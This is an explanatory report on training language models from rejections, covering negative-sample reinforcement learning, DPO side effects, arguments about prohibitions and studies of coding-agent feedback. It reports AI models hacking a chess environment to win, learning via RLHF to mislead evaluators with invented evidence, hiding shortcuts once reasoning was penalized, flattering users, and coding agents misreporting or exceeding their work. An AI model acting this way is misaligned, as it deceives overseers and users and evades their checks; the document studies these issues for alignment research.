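On a single attempt at a MATH problem, penalizing wrong answers worked almost as well as PPO and GRPO. With many attempts, it worked better than both because the model kept a wider variety of answers. Rewarding right answers concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found, and the model then solved fewer MATH problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. The differences on AIME are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so a score of 53.3% means solving two more problems than a score of 46.7%.

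The untrained model already solved 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, and training on wrong answers left that figure unchanged. The model could therefore already produce most of the right answers, and the penalties made them more frequent. Results from the second model, Qwen3-4B, offer similar evidence. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering and gets 94.5% of MATH problems right on one attempt. The researchers trained it with this mode off, and penalizing wrong answers brought it to 94.0%. Rewarding right answers alone brought no improvement.

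Zhu and colleagues concentrated on Qwen models because those models have strong priors, so a model weaker at mathematics might gain less. Performance also declined noticeably when they continued the penalties for hundreds of training steps. Adding rewards for right answers, at a tenth of the penalties' strength, prevented the decline and raised the single-attempt score on MATH to 76.6%.

Problems on which every attempt fails correspond to the case where B starts near zero. GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, so when all the attempts are wrong, none is below average and the model learns nothing from them. Penalizing every failure by a fixed amount avoids this, but Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *NGRPO* that it can make training collapse, with the model suddenly giving many more wrong answers. They instead calculated the average as if one extra attempt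 had been perfect, and limited how far each penalty could move the model. Their version solved 60% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts each, compared with 53.3% for GRPO, again a difference of two problems.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) worked out the target for training a model on rejections alone. The target is the starting model with the rejected answers removed and the rest rescaled, as in the example with A, B and C. To reach it, training has to lower the probability of the rejected answers while keeping the model close to its starting point. A penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, keeps the model close, and a number β sets the penalty's strength.

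Without the penalty, the training objective has no best solution, because the model's score keeps improving as A's probability approaches zero, even if all of that probability goes to C. With the penalty, each answer has a weight equal to its starting probability times β, or times (β − 1) if the answer was rejected. When none of the weights are negative, the best probabilities are proportional to them.

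| Strength of the penalty | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| β = 2 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| β below 1 | no best solution | no best solution | no best solution |

A penalty with β = 2 removes only part of the rejected probability, but the developer can repeat the process from the improved model. B then rises from 30% to 46% after the first round, 63% after the second and 77% after the third.

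Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained models on rejections alone, both in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, and with Gemma 2B, a small language model. In both settings, the penalty weight β had to be above about 1, and performance could collapse if it was too small. Learning from accepted outputs did not need the penalty.

They also trained a robot to stack objects, using recordings that included many bad attempts. Imitating all the recordings earned an average reward of 24. Adding extra training on the good actions raised this to 26, while adding penalties for the bad ones instead raised it to 77. Adding both raised it to 93. The researchers chose data with few good examples and many bad ones to make this effect strong, but a user who keeps rejecting drafts is in the same position.

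Zhu and colleagues got better results when they left out the KL penalty, probably because they penalized only answers the model had just given. Once the model stops giving a wrong answer, the penalties for that answer stop too. A method that trains on a fixed collection of rejected answers keeps penalizing them even after the model has stopped giving them.

### When a penalty raises the wrong answer

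Penalizing an answer that the model almost never gives can do more harm than good. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30%, a third answer 9.9% and a fourth 0.1%. If the user rejects the fourth, and training removes it and rescales the rest, their probabilities hardly change. But one penalty of the kind described earlier, with a step size of 1, raises the wrong answer from 60% to 68% and lowers the right one from 30% to 25%. This happens because the penalty raises every other answer's score in proportion to its probability, so the most likely answer gains the most.

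*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and shows that it gets worse as the rejected answer becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from single words to whole sequences. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the penalty on a rejected response once it becomes very unlikely. It argues that many rejections remain informative until that point.

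A related problem affects *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. If the preferred response falls from 30% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 10, so by DPO's measure the training has succeeded. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 50% to 89%.

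In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred response's probability. In one experiment, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely.

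This happens because models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Penalizing "Never" therefore also makes "No" less likely. Training moves the model in the direction of the difference between the two words' lists. Most of what the words share cancels out, so that direction may favour an unrelated word or even one with the opposite meaning.

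The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to refuse dangerous requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, and the preferred one was whichever a scoring model rated higher. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, because penalizing the lower-rated refusal made the model less likely to refuse at all. The rate did not drop when the researchers trained only on the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar representations in the model.

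Researchers disagree about how much similar pairs contribute to likelihood displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including the squeezing effect and limited model capacity. More training doesn't necessarily fix it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), ten preferred responses all became steadily less likely during DPO training.

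The same problem occurs in training that doesn't use pairs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalties in GRPO can leave right answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives an example in which the model answered "North Queensland" when the right answer was "North Queensland Cowboys", so the penalty fell on two of the right answer's three words. A manager who rejects a draft only for its tone could cause the same effect, because the draft she wants would share most of its words.

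### Which wrong answers teach the most

A near miss can also be the most useful output to reject. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions that look sound but reach the wrong answer. They then paired these solutions, as the rejected responses, with right answers and used the pairs for DPO on models that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

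| Model | Before DPO | After rejecting ordinary wrong answers | After rejecting plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible wrong answers raised scores by about half a point or less, while training on ordinary ones made every model worse. The gains are too small to show that models learn much from plausible mistakes, but the losses suggest that adding more rejections can do harm. This fits the calculation in bits, where rejecting an output the producer expected to fail provides almost no information.

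It seems to conflict with the advice to avoid similar pairs. One difference is that each of Di's pairs contained a right answer and a wrong one, whereas most of the refusal pairs contained two acceptable responses. A small difference between responses is worth learning if it separates right from wrong, but training on the difference between two good refusals gains little and risks a lot.

Rejections can also be more useful than acceptances when the checks are incomplete. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on programming problems with only a few public tests. A program that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong, but on one benchmark 64.5% of the programs that passed were also wrong. Their method penalizes failures and never rewards a pass, but the strength of the penalties depends on how many attempts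 pass. If 4 of 16 pass, the penalties have a quarter of their full strength. If none pass, the method skips the problem, because nothing indicates which programs should become more likely.

Across programming, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts with this method, compared with 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% without training. On a single attempt at the CodeContests benchmark, however, it solved 37.2% of problems with GRPO, 26.9% with the new method and 25.0% without training. The new method was ahead only when the model had several tries, so a user who wants one good report may not see that benefit.

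### From wrong answers to unwanted ones

In the mathematics experiments, a program rejected answers that didn't match the known correct one. The rejections therefore came from a complete specification, even though the model never saw it. There were also many of them, with 8,192 attempts in each batch of Zhu's training. A finance manager has no answer key and may lose patience after rejecting three drafts.

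Abdolmaleki's work with Gemma 2B comes closer to training on what people want. The model wrote four responses to each of 500,000 prompts, and a scoring model trained on general human preferences ranked them. The researchers treated the bottom two as rejected. Gemma improved from these rejections alone, though it learned faster when they also used the top two. But the scores reflected what people in general tend to prefer, and a response could rank in the bottom two without anything being wrong with it. None of these experiments tested whether rejections alone can teach a model what one person wants but has not stated.

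### Cheng's argument for prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should nevertheless shift their efforts from learning what people prefer to learning what they reject. The paper, from March 2026, contains no new experiments. It offers an explanation for the success of methods like Zhu's, along these lines:

1. Errors are discrete, so an output either contains a given error or doesn't.
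2. They are finite, so someone could in principle list them all.
3. They are independent, so whether one prohibition is valid doesn't depend on the others.
4. People can check for them without knowing everything that makes an output good.
5. They are stable, so a false statement doesn't become true in another context.
6. Each new prohibition therefore removes some outputs and never readmits any, and the space of permitted outputs can only shrink.
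7. After enough prohibitions, any output that remains is approximately acceptable.

Cheng thinks preferences have none of these advantages. What counts as concise, helpful or the right amount of detail depends on what the reader knows, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it all. Cheng also blames comparisons for models' tendency to flatter users, because raters often prefer responses that agree with them. But a rater who dislikes being contradicted can also reject a response that contradicts them, so asking for rejections may not remove the problem.

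Some errors are clearly discrete, such as citing a court judgment that doesn't exist. Length and formality come in degrees. The manager can make length a yes-or-no matter by setting a two-page limit, but she then has to decide that two pages is right.

A finite list of errors can cover every wrong answer only if its entries are broad. There are infinitely many wrong answers to "68 + 57", and "do not give a wrong sum" prohibits them all, but only a model that can already add can follow it. Similarly, a model can follow "do not leave out anything the board needs" only if it already knows what the board needs, which is what the manager is trying to convey.

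Prohibitions can also conflict, although Cheng describes them as non-conflicting. Suppose the manager forbids naming employees and also forbids leaving a legal settlement unexplained. If explaining a settlement requires naming an employee, no report can satisfy both. Even logically independent prohibitions can interfere with one another in training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair of responses also changed the probability of similar responses, but had a negligible effect on unrelated ones. With many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another.

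Some errors are hard to check for, like the wrong figures in the manager's report. Even reliable rejections can leave most errors in place. In one of Xu and He's tests, a model looked for mistakes in its own answers to olympiad problems. About 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only 12.5% of all the wrong answers.

A false statement about a fixed date remains an error, as does a contradiction, but a user's criteria are more likely to change. Some EvalGen participants relaxed their criteria as they graded, so what had counted as an error no longer did.

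Penalizing one response in training can make a much worse one more common, as happened with the models that became less likely to refuse dangerous requests. This is possible because a trained model assigns probabilities to outputs and has no fixed boundary between permitted and forbidden ones. If the prohibitions were fixed and the system enforced every one, each new prohibition could only shrink the set of permitted outputs.

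### A smaller space with a larger share of bad outputs

Ruling out some outputs may not make it safer to choose from the rest. Suppose there are 100 possible drafts of the manager's report, 60 long and 40 short. Thirty of the long drafts and ten of the short ones are good, so 60% of all the drafts are bad. After seeing a few rambling drafts, the manager forbids long reports. Then she sees some confusing tables and forbids tables, which removes 20 of the short drafts, including eight good ones. That leaves 20 drafts, and 90% of them are bad.

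| Prohibitions | Drafts left | Good | Bad | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| No long reports | 40 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| No long reports or tables | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% |

The space has shrunk by four-fifths, and a draft picked at random is now much more likely to be bad. Both prohibitions were reasonable responses to bad drafts, but they were too broad.

Cheng could reply that a proper prohibition removes only bad outputs. Each prohibition would then lower the share of bad drafts, but the share might not fall far. If the manager can recognize only 20 of the 60 bad drafts, perfect prohibitions would remove those 20 and leave 80 drafts, half of them still bad. To leave approximately acceptable outputs, the prohibitions must cover nearly all the bad drafts and spare enough of the good ones, and they can shrink the space without doing either.

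Cheng also appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirmations can prove it. This makes a reliable rejection more decisive than an acceptance when the producer is testing a rule. But refuting one rule doesn't make the remaining rules nearly right, as the example of the pupil who adds two shows.

Cheng would use prohibitions to train for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and positive preferences to train for helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone, which "may resist negative specification". Much of what the manager wants belongs to the second group. A blank page contains no false figures, contradictions or private information, but it is useless to the board. She could forbid blank pages, and then reports without totals by department, but to write that second prohibition she has to know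 that the board needs the totals.

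## Outputs that pass without being what was wanted

A user can accept an output she didn't want for two reasons. She may miss a fault, which can happen even when the producer picks its drafts at random. Or the producer may be searching for whatever will pass, so that each time she forbids a bad option, it moves to the most similar one still allowed. Such a search can go through one visible fault after another until it reaches one she can't see, and it stops there because she accepts the output.

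### Hidden faults among a thousand drafts

Suppose a producer writes 1,000 drafts for the manager. Of these, 600 are sound, 300 have faults she can see, and 100 have hidden faults, such as outdated figures. She rejects the 300 and accepts the other 700, of which 100 (14.3%) are faulty. That is down from 40% of the original drafts, but she can't lower it further because the remaining faulty drafts look fine to her.

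Suppose the developer trains the producer on her verdicts until she finds nothing to reject. Training can achieve this by fixing the faults she can see or by hiding them.

| What happens to the 300 visible faults | Rejected | Accepted | Faulty share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects them, with no training | 300 | 700 | 14.3% |
| Training repairs them all | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Training repairs half and hides half | 0 | 1,000 | 25% |
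| Training hides them all | 0 | 1,000 | 40% |

The manager accepts every draft in the last three rows, so she can't tell which row she is in. A run of acceptances only puts an upper limit on how often she would see a fault. If training hides more than one in seven of the visible faults, or about 43 of the 300, the drafts she accepts are worse on average than those she accepted when she rejected the bad ones herself.

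Researchers often measure the *false positive rate*, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer accepts. Before training, the manager accepts 100 of 400 faulty drafts, or 25%. After training, the rate is 100% in all three cases, even when training has repaired every visible fault, because she can't see the faults that remain. A rising rate therefore doesn't prove that training has hidden any faults. It is fairer to compare the rates only on tasks that the producer gets wrong both before and after training. If training repairs the visible faults, only the 100 tasks whose faults were hidden from the start count, and the rate stays at 100%. If training hides the visible faults instead, all 400 tasks count, and the rate rises from 25% to 100%.

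### The nearest option not yet forbidden

Training may hide a fault because hiding it is easier than repairing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described the general pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital. If a system ranks option X highest and its programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the system may next choose the option most like X that escapes the penalty.

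His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. When it turns to cocaine, they penalize every drug on the official schedule, so it plans to research a new, unlisted drug. They forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on anyone. It then plans to build a separate machine to do this, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

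After the programmers forbid that too, the AI goes back to the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But the programmers have tested their penalties only against the options the AI could think of at the time. Later it thinks of altering people's brains directly, and by then it is too capable for anyone to edit its goal.

The manager could face a milder version. Suppose a producer scores 10 points for each report the manager accepts and loses one point for each hour of work. The manager can't spot wrong figures, but each quarter an auditor traces them to their source, and she then forbids that source.

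| Source of the figures | Correct? | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's staff file | No | 0 | 10 |
| Last year's figures plus 3% | No | 1 | 9 |
| An estimate from the published accounts | No | 2 | 8 |
| The current records | Yes | 8 | 2 |

Each prohibition moves the producer to the next option in the table, and after three the producer reaches the current records. In general, the user needs one prohibition for every wrong option that scores higher than the best right one. If the producer discovers another shortcut that takes three hours, she needs a fourth. She would need none if she could get the current records to the producer immediately, because using them would then score as well as using last year's file.

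This is also a problem for Cheng's claim that enough prohibitions leave approximately acceptable outputs. Even if only one remaining option in a million is bad, a search for the highest score will pick that option if it scores highest.

Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for something that serves a goal, so that whatever made a rejected output useful for that goal also makes similar outputs useful. Second, there must be too many possible outputs for anyone to list all the similar ones. In noughts and crosses, one can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the system must lack a complete specification of what people value. But a chess program has a complete specification of what counts as winning, because it can identify exactly which final positions are wins.

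People sometimes behave this way too. After a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that meets the law's wording but not its purpose.

### Learning what the prohibitions have in common

A learning system could treat each prohibition as an example of a more general rule. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a patch, "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. More patches follow for red vases and black vases. Armstrong suggests that the robot should work out what all the patches are meant to prevent, which is breaking vases.

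Armstrong points out that even the first patch needs some learning, because the robot has to recognize white vases in every location and light. One commenter objects that people never patch this narrowly. When a child breaks a white vase and his grandfather shouts at him, the child doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones.

Another commenter argues that neural networks would tend to generalize in the right direction, because they usually find a fairly simple pattern that fits their examples, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. A third replies that the simplest pattern can be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain its rewards more simply than a description of what those people value.

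Patches alone can't rule out a rule that is too strict. The rule "never move" satisfies every patch about vases, but a robot that follows it won't clean anything.

Armstrong then asks whether a system given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people could infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves the question open and worries that the system might learn to manipulate people instead. In a later comment, he writes that he no longer really agrees with the post, but doesn't say which parts.

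### Do language models meet the preconditions?

Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky on Arbital, accepted most of the argument but drew a different lesson from it. He thought it counted against one kind of design, in which a system maximizes an explicit goal and its designers add exceptions for bad results. He considered that approach "totally doomed" and expected reasonable researchers to avoid it. He thought that if nobody can define what they want, researchers should build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined.

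Yudkowsky suspected that other designs would have the same problem. Christiano had proposed agents that choose the action a person would most approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that these too would end up searching a rich space of options for the one that scores highest. They disagreed about whether advanced systems would search this way, not about what happens if they do.

Language models meet the second precondition because they write free text and code, and many also operate computers. They meet the third for most everyday requests, because those have no answer key.

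Whether the first precondition holds depends on what the model is doing. A model that answers a quick question may not be searching. But reinforcement learning is a search, since it tries many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model working on a long task may also search for ways to complete it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

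These models are now old, and a strong opponent, rather than a prohibition, kept them from winning the usual way. The experiment still shows a model finding another route to the same goal. It also shows that a specification can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. "Checkmate" defines winning on a chessboard, but these models were working on a computer, where one of them could edit the file that stored the board.

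Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's story, language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing what people usually mean. A chat assistant doesn't need a separate patch for each drug to see that "make people happy" doesn't mean heroin. But a model that understands an instruction may still not follow it, and training that rewards only the score can favour shortcuts. Researchers are still working out which pressures in training make these shortcuts more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, introduces a way to measure these pressures and notes that the discussion has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

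### When raters approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a scoring model to imitate people's judgments, then train the language model to get high scores.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with two scoring models, one based on people's verdicts on this task and one based on general preferences between chat responses. In the second, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot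 study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so mistakes that training fixed don't distort them.

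| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterward, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though training had never used those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt had passed 58.3% and an evaluator had still easily caught it. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including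 statistics.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The reward seems to matter more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later inspected the code and found that, in the reading task, the scoring models were never given the passage, so they could not identify the right answers. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore still learn to write persuasive answers, even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

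Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chat preferences. They showed both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern seems to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

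The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain models on the other two versions, although they found that the programming setup had also cut off about 35% of its prompts. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real reviewers often can't check everything.

Much like a scoring model that never sees the passage, the manager reads the report without the staff records. The producer may not have the current records either. The two studies suggest that training on approval is most likely to hide faults when the reviewer can't check and the producer can't easily be right. When both have the facts, being right can be the easiest way to win approval. The studies covered few models and tasks, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

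### The thumbs-up that flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night to limit the damage, and began returning users to the previous version on Monday.

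The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

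Users could read every word of these replies, so the faults were not hidden in the way that outdated figures are. But a single encouraging reply may be reasonable, and excessive agreement is easier to notice over many replies or after someone has acted on bad advice. Cheng blames comparisons for flattery, but users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response.

OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as its training. Before the release, it tested the new model with a small number of users, using measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The results were good, as expected of a model trained partly to please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

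### Penalizing what a model admits

Some faults are visible only in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A reviewer who reads it may learn that the model took a shortcut, such as exploiting a weak test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

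Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong, says that features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during the same run. If shortcuts themselves became more common at the same rate, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), though anyone who counted only the admissions would have thought the training was working.

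This was a small run that didn't produce a released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop. Google uses the example to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty applies to an admission whether or not the model gives up the shortcut, so one way to avoid the penalty is to leave the admission out.

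### Better-informed reviewers

One remedy is to give reviewers more of the information they need to check an output. *ContextRL* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30,000 wrong answers that had previously passed. More reference information helped the reviewers catch a larger share of these answers and narrowed the gap between a large reviewer and a much larger one. This fits the earlier finding that access to the right material can matter more than skill. Catching these answers also matters for training, because a model's performance fell on most benchmarks as the researchers mixed more of them into its training data.

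If the manager could check some of the figures and catch half of the hidden faults, she would accept 650 drafts, of which 50 (7.7%) would be faulty. But if the developer then trains the producer on her improved verdicts, training can shift the producer toward the faults she still misses.

The developer can limit this by keeping some checks out of training. An auditor could compare randomly chosen accepted drafts with the staff records and report the error rate without passing the individual verdicts to the producer. If 14.3% of accepted drafts are faulty, 20 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 40% are faulty, six checks give the same chance. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the audit looks good is in effect training on the audit as well.

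### Checks on outcomes

A developer can also judge an output by what happens after someone uses it. The manager's report may read well, but when departments start hiring, the board will find out whether the figures were right. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that feels good today and causes trouble next month. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and a user who never learns that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

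Outcomes also take time to appear and have many causes. If a department ends up short of staff, the report may have been wrong, or someone may have resigned. Outcomes are easier to check for code, because a developer can run a program on many more tests than an evaluator would write in ten minutes. The chess experiment shows that the record of the outcome also needs protection, since checking which side won is no use if the producer can edit the board.

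### Lists of what is permitted

Yudkowsky suggests listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. Any new option is then forbidden until someone approves it. The manager could permit staff figures only from the current records. This one permission would replace the three prohibitions and also block the shortcut that the producer discovers later.

The permission has to be precise, because "Use the staff file" would allow last year's version again. The system or an auditor also has to be able to enforce it, because a producer trained only on acceptances would gain by ignoring a rule that nobody checks.

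Permissions also exclude good options that nobody has thought of. If the manager permits only the report formats she has used before, the producer can't surprise her with a better one, and she may not know enough about what she wants to write a longer list. The producer could ask to use a new format and show her an example before sending anything to the board. She would again be judging one output at a time and could miss a fault just as easily, but she would see each new format before it could do any harm.

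## What happens when people correct AI systems turn by turn

Logs of real conversations show how often people reject an AI system's output. It is harder to tell whether those people got what they wanted, because a log usually ends soon after the user stops objecting. Many of the best logs come from programmers using *coding agents*, language models that can edit files and run commands. Programmers also save finished work in *commits*, so researchers can see what they finally kept.

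### Pushback in half of all turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from programmers who chose to log their conversations with coding agents publicly. The first release came out in April 2026. By September the collection had more than tripled to almost 18,000 sessions, with over 229,000 user messages from more than 700 projects.

A language model read each message, along with the conversation before it, and gave it one of four labels.

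| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information, clears up a misunderstanding or changes direction | "you changed the wrong file" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what was wrong | "undo that" |
| Failure report | Reports that the result doesn't work | "it's still crashing" |
| No pushback | Asks a question or moves on to the next task | "now add a login page" |

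Only the second label matches a bare rejection. A correction is a critique, and a failure report falls between the two because it describes a symptom but not always the fault. The researchers separately counted interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working.

In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in 4.5%, together about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. These rates are approximate because a model labelled the messages. On 100 messages that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind it was.

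Pushback was most common, at 74%, in two groups of tasks, one of which was work on the visible parts of websites and apps. People may find it hard to describe a page layout in advance, or notice a bad layout more easily than a bad database query.

Users may also push back because they have changed their minds, and a message such as "actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even when the agent made no mistake. But when Baumann and colleagues sorted whole sessions by how the user behaved, the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. Users who changed the goal accounted for no more than 8% of sessions. Most of these programmers seem to have known roughly what they wanted and worked out the details by reacting to what they saw.

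### How much of the code users kept

Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, up from 44.3% in the April release. Users deleted most of the rest. The increase may reflect better agents, but the mix of agents and projects also changed between the two releases.

Users kept a larger share of the agent's code, 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice known as *vibe coding*. The share was 55.9% when the user and the agent both contributed. The higher share doesn't show that the code was better. An automated scanner flagged 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in shared ones and 0.12 in those that people wrote themselves. A third of the warnings across all commits came from a single rule, so they are only a rough guide to danger. Both results fit the researchers' suggestion that vibe coders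 may have been checking the code less.

The figures for kept code are probably too high, because the public collection leaves out sessions in which users rejected all of the agent's work and gave up.

### What went wrong

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the disagreements. They combined 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from the first release of SWE-chat and the rest from another public source. A language model searched for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer objected. A second pass removed nearly half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

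An episode could belong to more than one kind.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a wrong or malformed command | 2.9% |

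One agent misread a developer who asked, "could we paginate?" It made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Rejections like this reveal something the user wanted but hadn't said. But the researchers traced only 15.4% of episodes to an unclear or incomplete request. In the largest group, 36.5%, the agent didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received. In another 26.9%, the researchers couldn't tell the cause from the conversation.

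An agent learns nothing new about the user from much of the pushback it receives. If she has already asked for a two-page report and receives six pages, her rejection repeats a requirement the agent should have used to rule out that draft. In learning models, this amounts to proposing something outside the candidate set, the outputs that could still be what she wants, so the rejection provides no information.

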